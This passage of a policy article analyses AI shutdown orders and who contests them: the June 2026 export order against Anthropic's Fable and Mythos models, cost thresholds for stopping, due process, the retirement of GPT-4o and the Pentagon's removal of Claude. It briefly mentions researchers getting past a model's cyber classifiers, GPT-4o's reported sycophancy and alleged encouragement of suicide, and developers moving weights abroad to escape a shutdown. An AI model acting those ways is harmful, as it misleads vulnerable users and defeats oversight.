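Claude and Codex agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been possible in 60%. After correction for chance, the agreement scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 out of a possible 1. Perez notes that such scores can look too low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Even so, the answers about whether a stop was possible are much less reliable than the answers about whether one happened.

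The hardest distinction was between a stop that was available and one for which authority was missing. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might reasonably call the stop available, and another might say that nobody had the authority to require it. The models' answers to this question differed in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available but unused. This choice works against the article's argument that the law is missing, and it may inflate the number of unused stops for agentic systems.

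The models were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which they had agreed, 5 needed correction. The overall share of incidents with no stop is more reliable. It was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and about 86% when Perez resolved the contested cases the other way.

The figure of 506 legal gaps out of 632, or 80%, is much more fragile because it depends on a coding rule about AI-generated content. The rule counted harms from deepfakes and other fabricated media on platforms as legal gaps, on the ground that the main things missing were a duty to remove such media and a remedy that works across borders. Claude cites the rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases, Codex for 322, and both for 249.

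Perez tested part of this effect. The rule had settled a disagreement between the models in 78 of the 506 cases. The legal share would fall from 80% to 68% if those 78 were technical gaps, or to 77% if a stop had been available in them. But the rule also influenced cases on which the models agreed. If all 249 cases in which both models cited the rule were technical gaps, the legal share would be 257 of 632, or about 41%. That assumption is extreme, since many deepfake victims do lack a legal remedy, but it shows that the coding rule could determine whether most of the gaps look legal or technical.

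Either label is defensible. Nobody can reliably screen out such content before it appears, a limit noted in the study's coding rules. Even when a law gives a victim the right to have a deepfake removed, someone still has to find the copies.

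## When the developer or operator contests the shutdown

In a contested shutdown, a party with an interest in keeping the system running disputes the stop. If a regulator ordered the small firm to halt its bill-paying agent, the firm could dispute five things:

- The facts: the firm may blame a supplier's mistyped invoice for the wrong payments and insist that the agent works properly.
- The authority: the firm may doubt that this regulator can give this order.
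- The scope: the firm may accept a halt to payments to new suppliers, but not to the electricity company.
- The timing: the firm may ask to finish the day's payroll first.
- The conditions for restarting: the firm may want to know what it has to prove, and to whom, before it can run the agent again.

Only a court can decide whether the regulator had the power to halt the agent, even if an engineer's tests show that the agent works. The firm can obey an order while disputing it, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

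### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that might help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders could use it.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take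 both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Politico, as relayed by Digital Today, reported that officials had asked for a withdrawal within 24 hours. In any case, Anthropic left the models running.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed a government licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

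That was apparently the intention. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Lutnick that the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The programmer Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

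### Whether the model was dangerous

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He argued that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) compares this account with Anthropic's and finds the facts unclear.

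Other officials gave other reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited a report that a Chinese group had already used Mythos, though thezvi cites later reporting that this was a brief incident from weeks earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

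In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the results it had seen from the bypass were a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about. It argued that if this were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, hardly any developer could release a new model.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked what defenders normally ask.

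This is strong evidence that the demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass is, since someone might use the same technique for something worse. Although thezvi thinks the government had no case, the post proposes a fair test, which is to take real software with flaws that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't, and see whether people can exploit them using the bypass on Fable. Officials could have asked for this test in the first week, and they would have learned more from it than from either side's description of Amazon's report.

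### Whether the order was lawful, and how far it reached

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

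The department had never before treated access to a running model as an export. It had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein considers the government's legal basis plausible, partly because the rules define "technology" broadly enough that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count. The department could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers, which Anthropic itself often warns about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can also work backwards from a finished program to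 its source code, with difficulty, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exclude finished programs.

The order was also much wider than the danger officials described. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including people in allied countries. The reported bypass was of Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos, so cyber-defenders lost a tool they were using with the government's support. It also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem.

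Officials could have issued a narrower order. Fable already passed some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and officials could have required Anthropic to do the same with every request involving computer code until it fixed the bypass. Programmers would have lost the better model, but most other users would have noticed little. Officials might reasonably have doubted classifiers that someone had just bypassed, but code is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose.

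### How the models came back

The letter of June 12 set no conditions for ending the ban, and officials gave inconsistent ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the bypass, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could meet the first condition itself but could do little about the second.

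On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

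By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The classifier addressed the stated danger, but some of the promises concerned future models and had little bearing on whether Fable was safe to switch back on. Anthropic may therefore have been offering concessions in return for Fable's release as well as proving that it was safe. Still, an official who had just heard about a serious risk from Amazon instead of Anthropic would have had good reason to want earlier warning next time.

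The two sides agreed on more than their dispute suggested. Days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Those protections were especially relevant because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, similarly complain that the kill-switch proposals that followed leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when.

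Kessler defended the government's flexibility, telling the committee he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He is right that legislators may not foresee the next danger, but they can still set in advance who decides, how soon the developer gets a hearing and who checks the evidence.

### Stopping first and hearing objections afterwards

Officials who suspect a serious danger often want to stop the system at once and argue later. The case for doing so has three premises: delay is harmful, a wrongful stop can be repaired, and review will be prompt.

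Delay is dangerous if the threat is real and the shutdown would prevent it. Spending another day hearing from Anthropic's engineers would have been very risky if Sacks was right about the cyber weapon. But if attackers could get the same help from other models that stayed online, the delay would have added almost no risk. The danger of delay therefore depends on the facts in dispute, so officials can't cite it as a reason not to examine them.

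The second premise is only partly true. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on with nothing missing, but it could not recover the income of those weeks or the customers who stopped trusting it. Alex Stamos, a security expert quoted by thezvi, said that companies were already signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. Losses to users, such as the weeks when cyber-defenders went without Mythos, can be even harder to compensate for.

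The third premise failed in June, when Anthropic negotiated with the department that had issued the order, and no independent party reviewed it. On June 23, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

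Anthropic might still have done better to take Fable down voluntarily first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Even thezvi, who calls the government's claims nonsense, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down and argued afterwards. A few days without Fable would have done less harm than 19. But a company that obeys any unexplained demand within 90 minutes invites more of them.

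### How sure an official has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *C* the cost of a wrongful stop, and *L* the loss that a justified stop prevents, after subtracting what the stop itself costs. An official who stops the system risks wasting *C* if it is harmless, an average loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. An official who leaves it running risks an average loss of *pL*. Stopping is better when *pL* is larger, which means when

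*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 1/10, so the official should stop the system if it is more than 10% likely to be dangerous. Among stops made just above that threshold, about nine in ten will turn out to be unnecessary. A stop can therefore be wrongful in hindsight and still have been the right decision, and many false alarms do not prove that officials were careless.

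The rule also shows why Anthropic's comparison with other models was so important. If attackers can do the same harm with models that remain available, the stop prevents nothing and *C* is wasted, so the stop would be unjustified even if the model were certain to be dangerous.

*C* grows with the length of the stop. Suppose that halting a service costs $1 million a week, and that a flaw in it, if real, would cause a single loss of $10 million unless the service stays off until engineers fix the flaw. *L* is then $10 million minus the cost of the stop, so it shrinks as *C* grows.

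| Time needed for the fix | Cost of the stop (*C*) | Loss prevented, minus that cost (*L*) | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $1 million | $9 million | 10% |
| 3 weeks | $3 million | $7 million | 30% |
| 5 weeks | $5 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 9 weeks | $9 million | $1 million | 90% |

A shutdown of more than ten weeks would cost more than the flaw could, so it would not be worthwhile even if the flaw were definitely real.

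If customers leave during the stop, the threshold rises faster. With costs of 1, 2 and 3 million dollars in successive weeks, a three-week stop costs 6 million dollars and is justified only if the probability of danger is at least 60%.

An official who reviews the stop partway through should ignore the money already lost. After two weeks of a three-week stop at the constant rate, continuing would lose only one million more, so the threshold for continuing is back to 10%. This reasoning is correct but easy to abuse. If the fix is always one week away, an agency can justify one more week indefinitely, and the total loss may far exceed what it would have accepted at the start.

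Prompt review can make a stop worthwhile when the evidence is too weak for a long one. Suppose that the probability of danger is 15%, the fix takes three weeks, and an independent test can establish after one week whether the flaw is real. The average losses are:

- Leave the service running: 0.15 × 10 = 1.50 million dollars.
- Stop it for three weeks without testing: 3 million, whether or not the flaw is real.
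- Stop it, test, and restart after a week if the flaw isn't real: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.30 million.

Stopping first is the best choice here only because the test is quick. If the test took two weeks, the third option would cost 2.15 million, and the official should leave the service running. The two choices break even when the test takes between 8 and 9 days.

The formula gives a dollar lost by the developer the same weight as a dollar lost by anyone else, but the people making the estimates do not. The developer bears most of *C* and may bear little of *L*, so it has a motive to exaggerate *C* and play down *L*. Officials have the opposite motive, because the public will blame them for a disaster and may never notice what an unnecessary stop cost. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy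 humanity. Officials who answer to a frightened public will probably stop systems too often, at least until a stop goes badly wrong.

### Due process in an emergency

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and companies count as persons for this purpose. Due process usually includes a chance to be heard. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether that chance must come first. Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The Court weighed three things:

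- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that such decisions rested mostly on written medical reports, that he had been able to respond in writing, and that he could have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture. Back pay is a poor remedy for those losses, and the premise that wrongful stops can be repaired has the same weakness.

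In an emergency the government's interest weighs more, and it can often act before holding a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous surface mining at once. The mining company could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. Two years earlier, in *Barry v. Barchi*, the Court reviewed New York's 15-day suspension of a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test. It allowed the suspension without a prior hearing but objected that the trainer had no assurance of a prompt hearing afterwards, so he might have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove its case.

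The June order, which lasted 18 days, raises the same concern. Anthropic's losses were large, and the risk of a mistake was high because officials gave the company few details it could answer. An inexpensive safeguard would have been to show the evidence to a few Anthropic employees with security clearance and let them respond within a day. If secrecy or urgency made even that impossible, a hearing within the following week would have been the obvious substitute.

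A court might not have reached these questions. The Export Control Reform Act is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Constitutional claims remain possible, but the Supreme Court held in 1904, in a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The best counterargument is that this order also cut off Americans in the United States, as Lutnick knew it would.

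Emergency orders also tend to end before courts rule on them. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, dismissed an exporter's appeal over arms licences because the State Department had dropped its policy of refusing them, and it also set aside the lower court's judgment. An agency can avoid a ruling by withdrawing a contested order or policy before the court decides, which helps the company contesting it but leaves later companies with no precedent.

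### The Boeing 737 MAX and the deepwater drilling ban

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how deadly it can be for an agency to delay a shutdown when it has evidence of a real danger. After one of the aircraft crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the flight-control software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. The FAA still saw no basis for a grounding until three days later, when new evidence showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways.

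Boeing insisted that the 737 MAX was safe but publicly supported grounding it. The company and the FAA disagreed more over when the plane could fly again. Boeing kept predicting an early return, and in December 2019 the head of the FAA told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. Boeing knew what it had to repair, and the FAA did not accept its confidence in the plane as a substitute for the repairs. The FAA lifted the grounding after 20 months, once it had approved software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one and had required wiring changes and new pilot training.

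The government had a weaker case for its ban on deepwater drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28 the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling in more than 500 feet of water, which stopped work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied boats to the rigs, sued together with other service companies. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the ban on June 22. He found that the department had not adequately explained why one rig's failure meant that all the others were dangerous, or why it had set the limit at 500 feet. The department's report had also given the false impression that outside engineers supported the ban.

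The companies won within a month but gained almost nothing, because on July 12 the department issued a second ban that covered much the same rigs. This ban defined the rigs by their equipment and gave fuller reasons. One of the better reasons was that the spill had tied up the ships and equipment that a second spill would require. In the stopping rule's terms, *L* was unusually high that summer and fell once engineers had sealed the well in September. The department lifted the ban in October for rigs that met new safety rules, but it took until the end of February 2011 to approve the first new permit for the kind of well it had halted. Feldman held the department in contempt for how it had responded to his ruling, but an appeals court reversed him because his order had blocked only the first ban.

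Like the drilling ban, the June order was broad and thinly explained, but it had no end date. It also lacked the kind of public list of repairs that made the 737 MAX grounding work. A court can force an agency to explain itself, but judging from *Hornbeck*, that does not get a stopped system running again. The boat companies could also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but a company fighting an export control order cannot.

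A right to challenge an order is less useful to a company that depends on the agency it would have to sue. In both *Hornbeck* and the June affair, the party that sued was not the one whose work the government had stopped. Oil companies needed the Interior Department's goodwill for their next permit, and Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's for its next model. The thezvi post argues that suing might have looked like a declaration of war on the White House.

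### Remedies for the stopped company

A narrow order reduces *C* from the start, but to write one, officials have to know which part of the system is dangerous and whether the developer can isolate it. If they don't know this yet, they can issue a broad order that narrows on fixed dates. Lutnick's letter of June 26 narrowed the first order, but that took two weeks, and nothing had obliged him to do it.

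An expiry date makes the agency review the evidence again. In American courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. A similar limit would have ended the June order, or made officials justify it, on June 26. A developer could withhold test results until the order expires, even though the danger continues, so the time limit should be paused whenever the developer fails to provide requested evidence. Each extension should also require new findings, which would address the problem of a fix that is repeatedly said to be a week away.

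Independent technical review needs a reviewer whom neither side controls, and nobody in June fully qualified. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, but the centre is part of the Commerce Department. Moussouris received Amazon's report from Anthropic. The researchers and Moussouris may well have been right, but a judge or a member of Congress who distrusted one side could dismiss the expert connected to it.

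A shared way to measure the danger would help whoever does the review. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has begun to draft a scale that scores bypasses on four criteria. The first two are how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with, which together roughly measure *L*. The other two are how much work it takes to turn the bypass into an attack and how easily people can discover it, which affect how long officials can safely wait. On this scale, Amazon's demonstration would have scored very low for capability if Anthropic's tests were accurate. Companies that sell models gain from low scores, so they should not have the final say on the scale.

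Restart conditions should be public, and the developer must be able to meet them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the threat and the steps that would remove it. Writing good conditions is harder for a model than for an aircraft. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer, so requiring safeguards that nobody can ever bypass would amount to a permanent ban. A developer can meet a requirement to block one reported technique, but close variants may still work. A reasonable compromise would be to have outside testers try variants for a fixed number of days, and to let the model return if they gain nothing that weaker models don't already offer.

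Compensation is the remedy companies are least likely to get. Federal law shields the government from most damages claims over policy judgements, and courts rarely treat a temporary safety ban as a taking of property that requires payment. A private company that wins a temporary injunction normally has to provide security so that its opponent can recover some of the cost if the injunction proves wrongful, but the court rule that requires this exempts the federal government.

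Paying for every wrongful stop could make officials too timid, since nine in ten stops at a 10% threshold would lead to a payment. But payment also encourages cooperation. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for the healthy birds it destroys to contain avian flu, partly so that they report outbreaks early. Developers who expected some compensation might likewise report a dangerous flaw sooner and argue less about the stop. A modest scheme could cover direct costs but not lost profits, and exclude developers who had hidden the problem. Developers would receive full damages only if officials had no reasonable basis for the stop at the time, whatever later tests showed.

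### When the operator does not comply

Some delay is unavoidable even when an operator complies, as when Anthropic needed more than four hours to withdraw its models. A deadline is fair only if the operator has practised the shutdown and knows how long it takes. An operator may also stall because every extra day brings in money. A fixed penalty is a poor remedy because systems' incomes differ so much. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would set a fine of up to 20 million dollars a day, which is many times the daily income of a system that earns 500 million dollars a year but less than the roughly 27 million a day earned by a system with an annual income of 10 billion. Tying the fine to the system's income would avoid this problem.

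Partial compliance is harder to detect. The small firm might halt its main agent but leave the helper emailing suppliers, through carelessness or because the order mentioned only one agent. Vague orders make this worse. On a literal reading, thezvi argues, Anthropic could have kept answering foreigners' questions from servers in the United States, because it would not have been exporting the model itself, though the post calls doing so "utterly insane". Whether a company does more or less than a vague order requires will depend on how cautious it is, so the order should name the agents, accounts and servers that have to stop. Officials should then check outside records, such as the bank's, to confirm that they did.

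An operator may also move the system out of the regulator's jurisdiction. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person behind the wheel was monitoring each car. A week later California revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor had welcomed the company. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian there in 2018. A California permit might not have prevented such a crash, but revoking the registrations had only moved the testing to another state.

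If a regulator orders a cloud company to shut down the billing agent's server, the firm can rent another one abroad within minutes. The order should therefore apply to the firm and its managers as well as the machine. Courts can enforce such orders against people within their jurisdiction. In 1952, the US Supreme Court allowed an injunction against an American who was selling counterfeit Bulova watches in Mexico. If the operator is abroad, officials can ask a domestic bank or tool provider to refuse the agent's requests. This stops the agent's activity in their country but leaves it running elsewhere.

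Export controls would have a stronger legal basis against a developer that tries to move its model abroad than they had in June. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export law, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Sending them to a foreign server to escape a shutdown would be an export in the ordinary sense. Once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, however, neither an export ban nor a shutdown order can recall the copies.

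## When people who depend on the system contest the shutdown

People who depend on a system can lose more from a shutdown than its developer does, and most have no part in the dispute. A hospital may not learn that its AI supplier has received a shutdown order until the software stops responding. How much weight the hospital's objection deserves depends on what it uses the system for.

### Safety, business and companionship

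If a hospital uses an AI system to check drug doses, a patient could get a fatal dose if the system is shut down without a replacement. The patients have the strongest claim of any dependants. Nobody should shut the system down before they have a safe alternative, unless leaving it on is more dangerous. But their claim is to safe care rather than to this particular system, so it ends once pharmacists are checking the doses by hand.

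The small firm with the bill-paying agent depends on it for business. The firm loses time and money if the agent is stopped, and it can fairly ask for notice, a copy of its data and whatever its contract promises. It can't fairly ask for much more, since it chose the agent and could have kept another way to pay its bills. Sometimes, though, a firm's business dependence hides the fact that other people depend on the agent for their safety. If the firm delivers oxygen to patients at home and the agent also schedules the deliveries, the patients depend on it too, and they may never have heard of it.

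Some people talk to a chatbot every evening and would grieve if it disappeared. Their dependence on it for companionship entitles them to an honest warning, time to adjust and a copy of their conversations. It probably does not oblige a company to run a model forever, or outweigh a danger to other people. But losing the chatbot can also endanger someone at risk of suicide, so the company should help such users reach a person before it switches the model off.

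### How much notice a dependant needs

A fallback is another way of getting the same service while the system is off. Let *F* be the time a dependant needs to bring in a fallback, and *T* the longest outage it can tolerate. A long stop without warning harms the dependant if *F* is greater than *T*, and the difference is the notice it needs:

notice = *F* − *T*

Suppose a hospital can tolerate 4 hours without its system and needs 3 days to bring in a replacement. It needs 72 − 4 = 68 hours' notice of a shutdown. With only 24 hours' notice, the replacement would start 48 hours after the shutdown, 44 hours too late. An office that also needs 3 days but can tolerate a week without its system needs no notice, because it could start looking for a replacement on the day of the shutdown and still have four days to spare.

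The hospital can reduce the notice it needs by shortening *F* or lengthening *T*. If it keeps a second system on standby that staff can start within two hours, it needs no notice. Officials who suspect a fault could also pause the service for three hours to investigate without warning anyone, because a pause that short would harm neither the hospital nor the office.

A single figure for a whole organisation can mislead, because the hospital might manage for only a few hours without dose checks but for weeks without billing software. The fallback may also be worse than the original system, in which case some harm continues after the fallback starts. And the figures come mostly from the dependants, who have a reason to exaggerate *F* if a large number will delay a shutdown they oppose.

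### GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and the company restored the model for them within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

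Researchers analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found emotional attachment to the model in about 27% and dependence on it for work in about 13%. This gives some support to the prediction in *Can't we just unplug it?* that attachment may create as much resistance to a shutdown as economic need. However, the posts came from people campaigning to save an unusually friendly chatbot, so they are weak evidence about AI users in general.

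OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on February 13, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was probably several hundred thousand people. In *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had not given the "plenty of notice" it had promised. A petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked for a setting that would let paying users keep the model indefinitely.

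OpenAI went ahead with the shutdown. Programmers could still reach the model through OpenAI's API, but that was little help to people who only knew how to use the app. OpenAI treats large organisations more gently, and its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers them some older models for a limited transition period if their work relies on one.

The protesters had obtained about six more months with GPT-4o, and OpenAI credits them with improvements to the personality of its later models. But OpenAI had to keep an old model running for a small group, and the extension may also have harmed people. A user's attachment to a system is good evidence that shutting it down will hurt, but it is not evidence that the system is safe for that user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that critics had found a version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it bordered on sycophantic. By November 2025,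 several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged relatives who died by suicide. OpenAI did not give the lawsuits as a reason for retiring the model, but if the families are right, it was dangerous to some of the people most attached to it.

### The Argus II implants

The Argus II was a retinal implant that let blind people see crude patches of light and dark. Its users depended on a machine that only its maker, Second Sight, could maintain, though it was not an AI agent. More than 350 people received one. The device, surgery and rehabilitation together cost about 500,000 dollars, according to BioEdge, and insurance covered 80% of this.

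Second Sight began phasing out the implant in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant. It wrote to patients that July, promising to keep supporting their devices, and then ran into financial trouble. When patient Jeroen Perk's system broke in November 2020, he had "no vision, no Argus, and no support from Second Sight", Patient Safety Learning reports. Another patient, Ross Doerr, told Science Friday that lifetime support turned out to mean "the life of the company making the promise". In fact, the company stopped supporting their devices while it was still in business. According to BioEdge, it raised 57.5 million dollars from investors in June 2021.

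Nobody ordered Second Sight's retinal implants to stop working. Each one works until something breaks, such as a wire, according to an IEEE Spectrum investigation quoted in Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*. The shutdown therefore happens one patient at a time, and nobody could announce a date for it. By early 2022, patients could no longer get upgrades or repairs, and Second Sight was planning to merge with a maker of drug delivery implants, according to Fierce Biotech. The patients' complaints had brought them little besides publicity.

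No other device could take over from a failed implant, so *F* was effectively infinite and no amount of notice would have been enough. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. At a minimum, the maker should have to pay for a stock of spare parts before the first operation, and deposit its designs and software with a third party that can release them to another repairer. Unlike a promise of support, both protections would survive the maker's bankruptcy.

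### The Pentagon and Claude

In the US military's dispute with Anthropic, the government ordered the stop, Anthropic fought it, and many of the military's own staff wanted to keep the product. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months for a handover to another supplier and wrote that the military would "never be held hostage" by technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The US and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

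Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. By then Claude was hard to remove. It was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and Palantir, a defence software company, had used it in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping models was simple, but that getting security approval, rebuilding whatever people had built around Claude, and retraining the staff were slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

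Staff and contractors objected mostly in private. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some were "slow-rolling" the change, and that one agency's information chief was betting on a settlement before the deadline. People using Excel took back some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets. One contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

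The objectors obtained a narrow exception and some extra time. An internal memo allowed a unit to keep Claude beyond six months for critical work "where no viable alternative exists", if senior leaders approved its plan for managing the risk. The memo also required Claude to be removed from nuclear and missile defence systems first, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about two-thirds of the transition was complete in June and about 90% in September. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 216 days after the formal designation and 36 days past the 180-day limit.

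It is unclear how complete the stop was at any point. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military was still using it in the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran (reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). In November, Michael told CNBC only that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", supply chain work or the uses that Anthropic refuses.

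Even so, the transition took about seven months, much less than the 12 to 18 that the contractor had predicted for certification alone. Perhaps people who depend on a system overestimate how long they need to replace it, or perhaps officials in a hurry relaxed their standards. Michael says that users like the replacements better, but he ran the negotiations that failed, so he has a reason to defend the outcome. He also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

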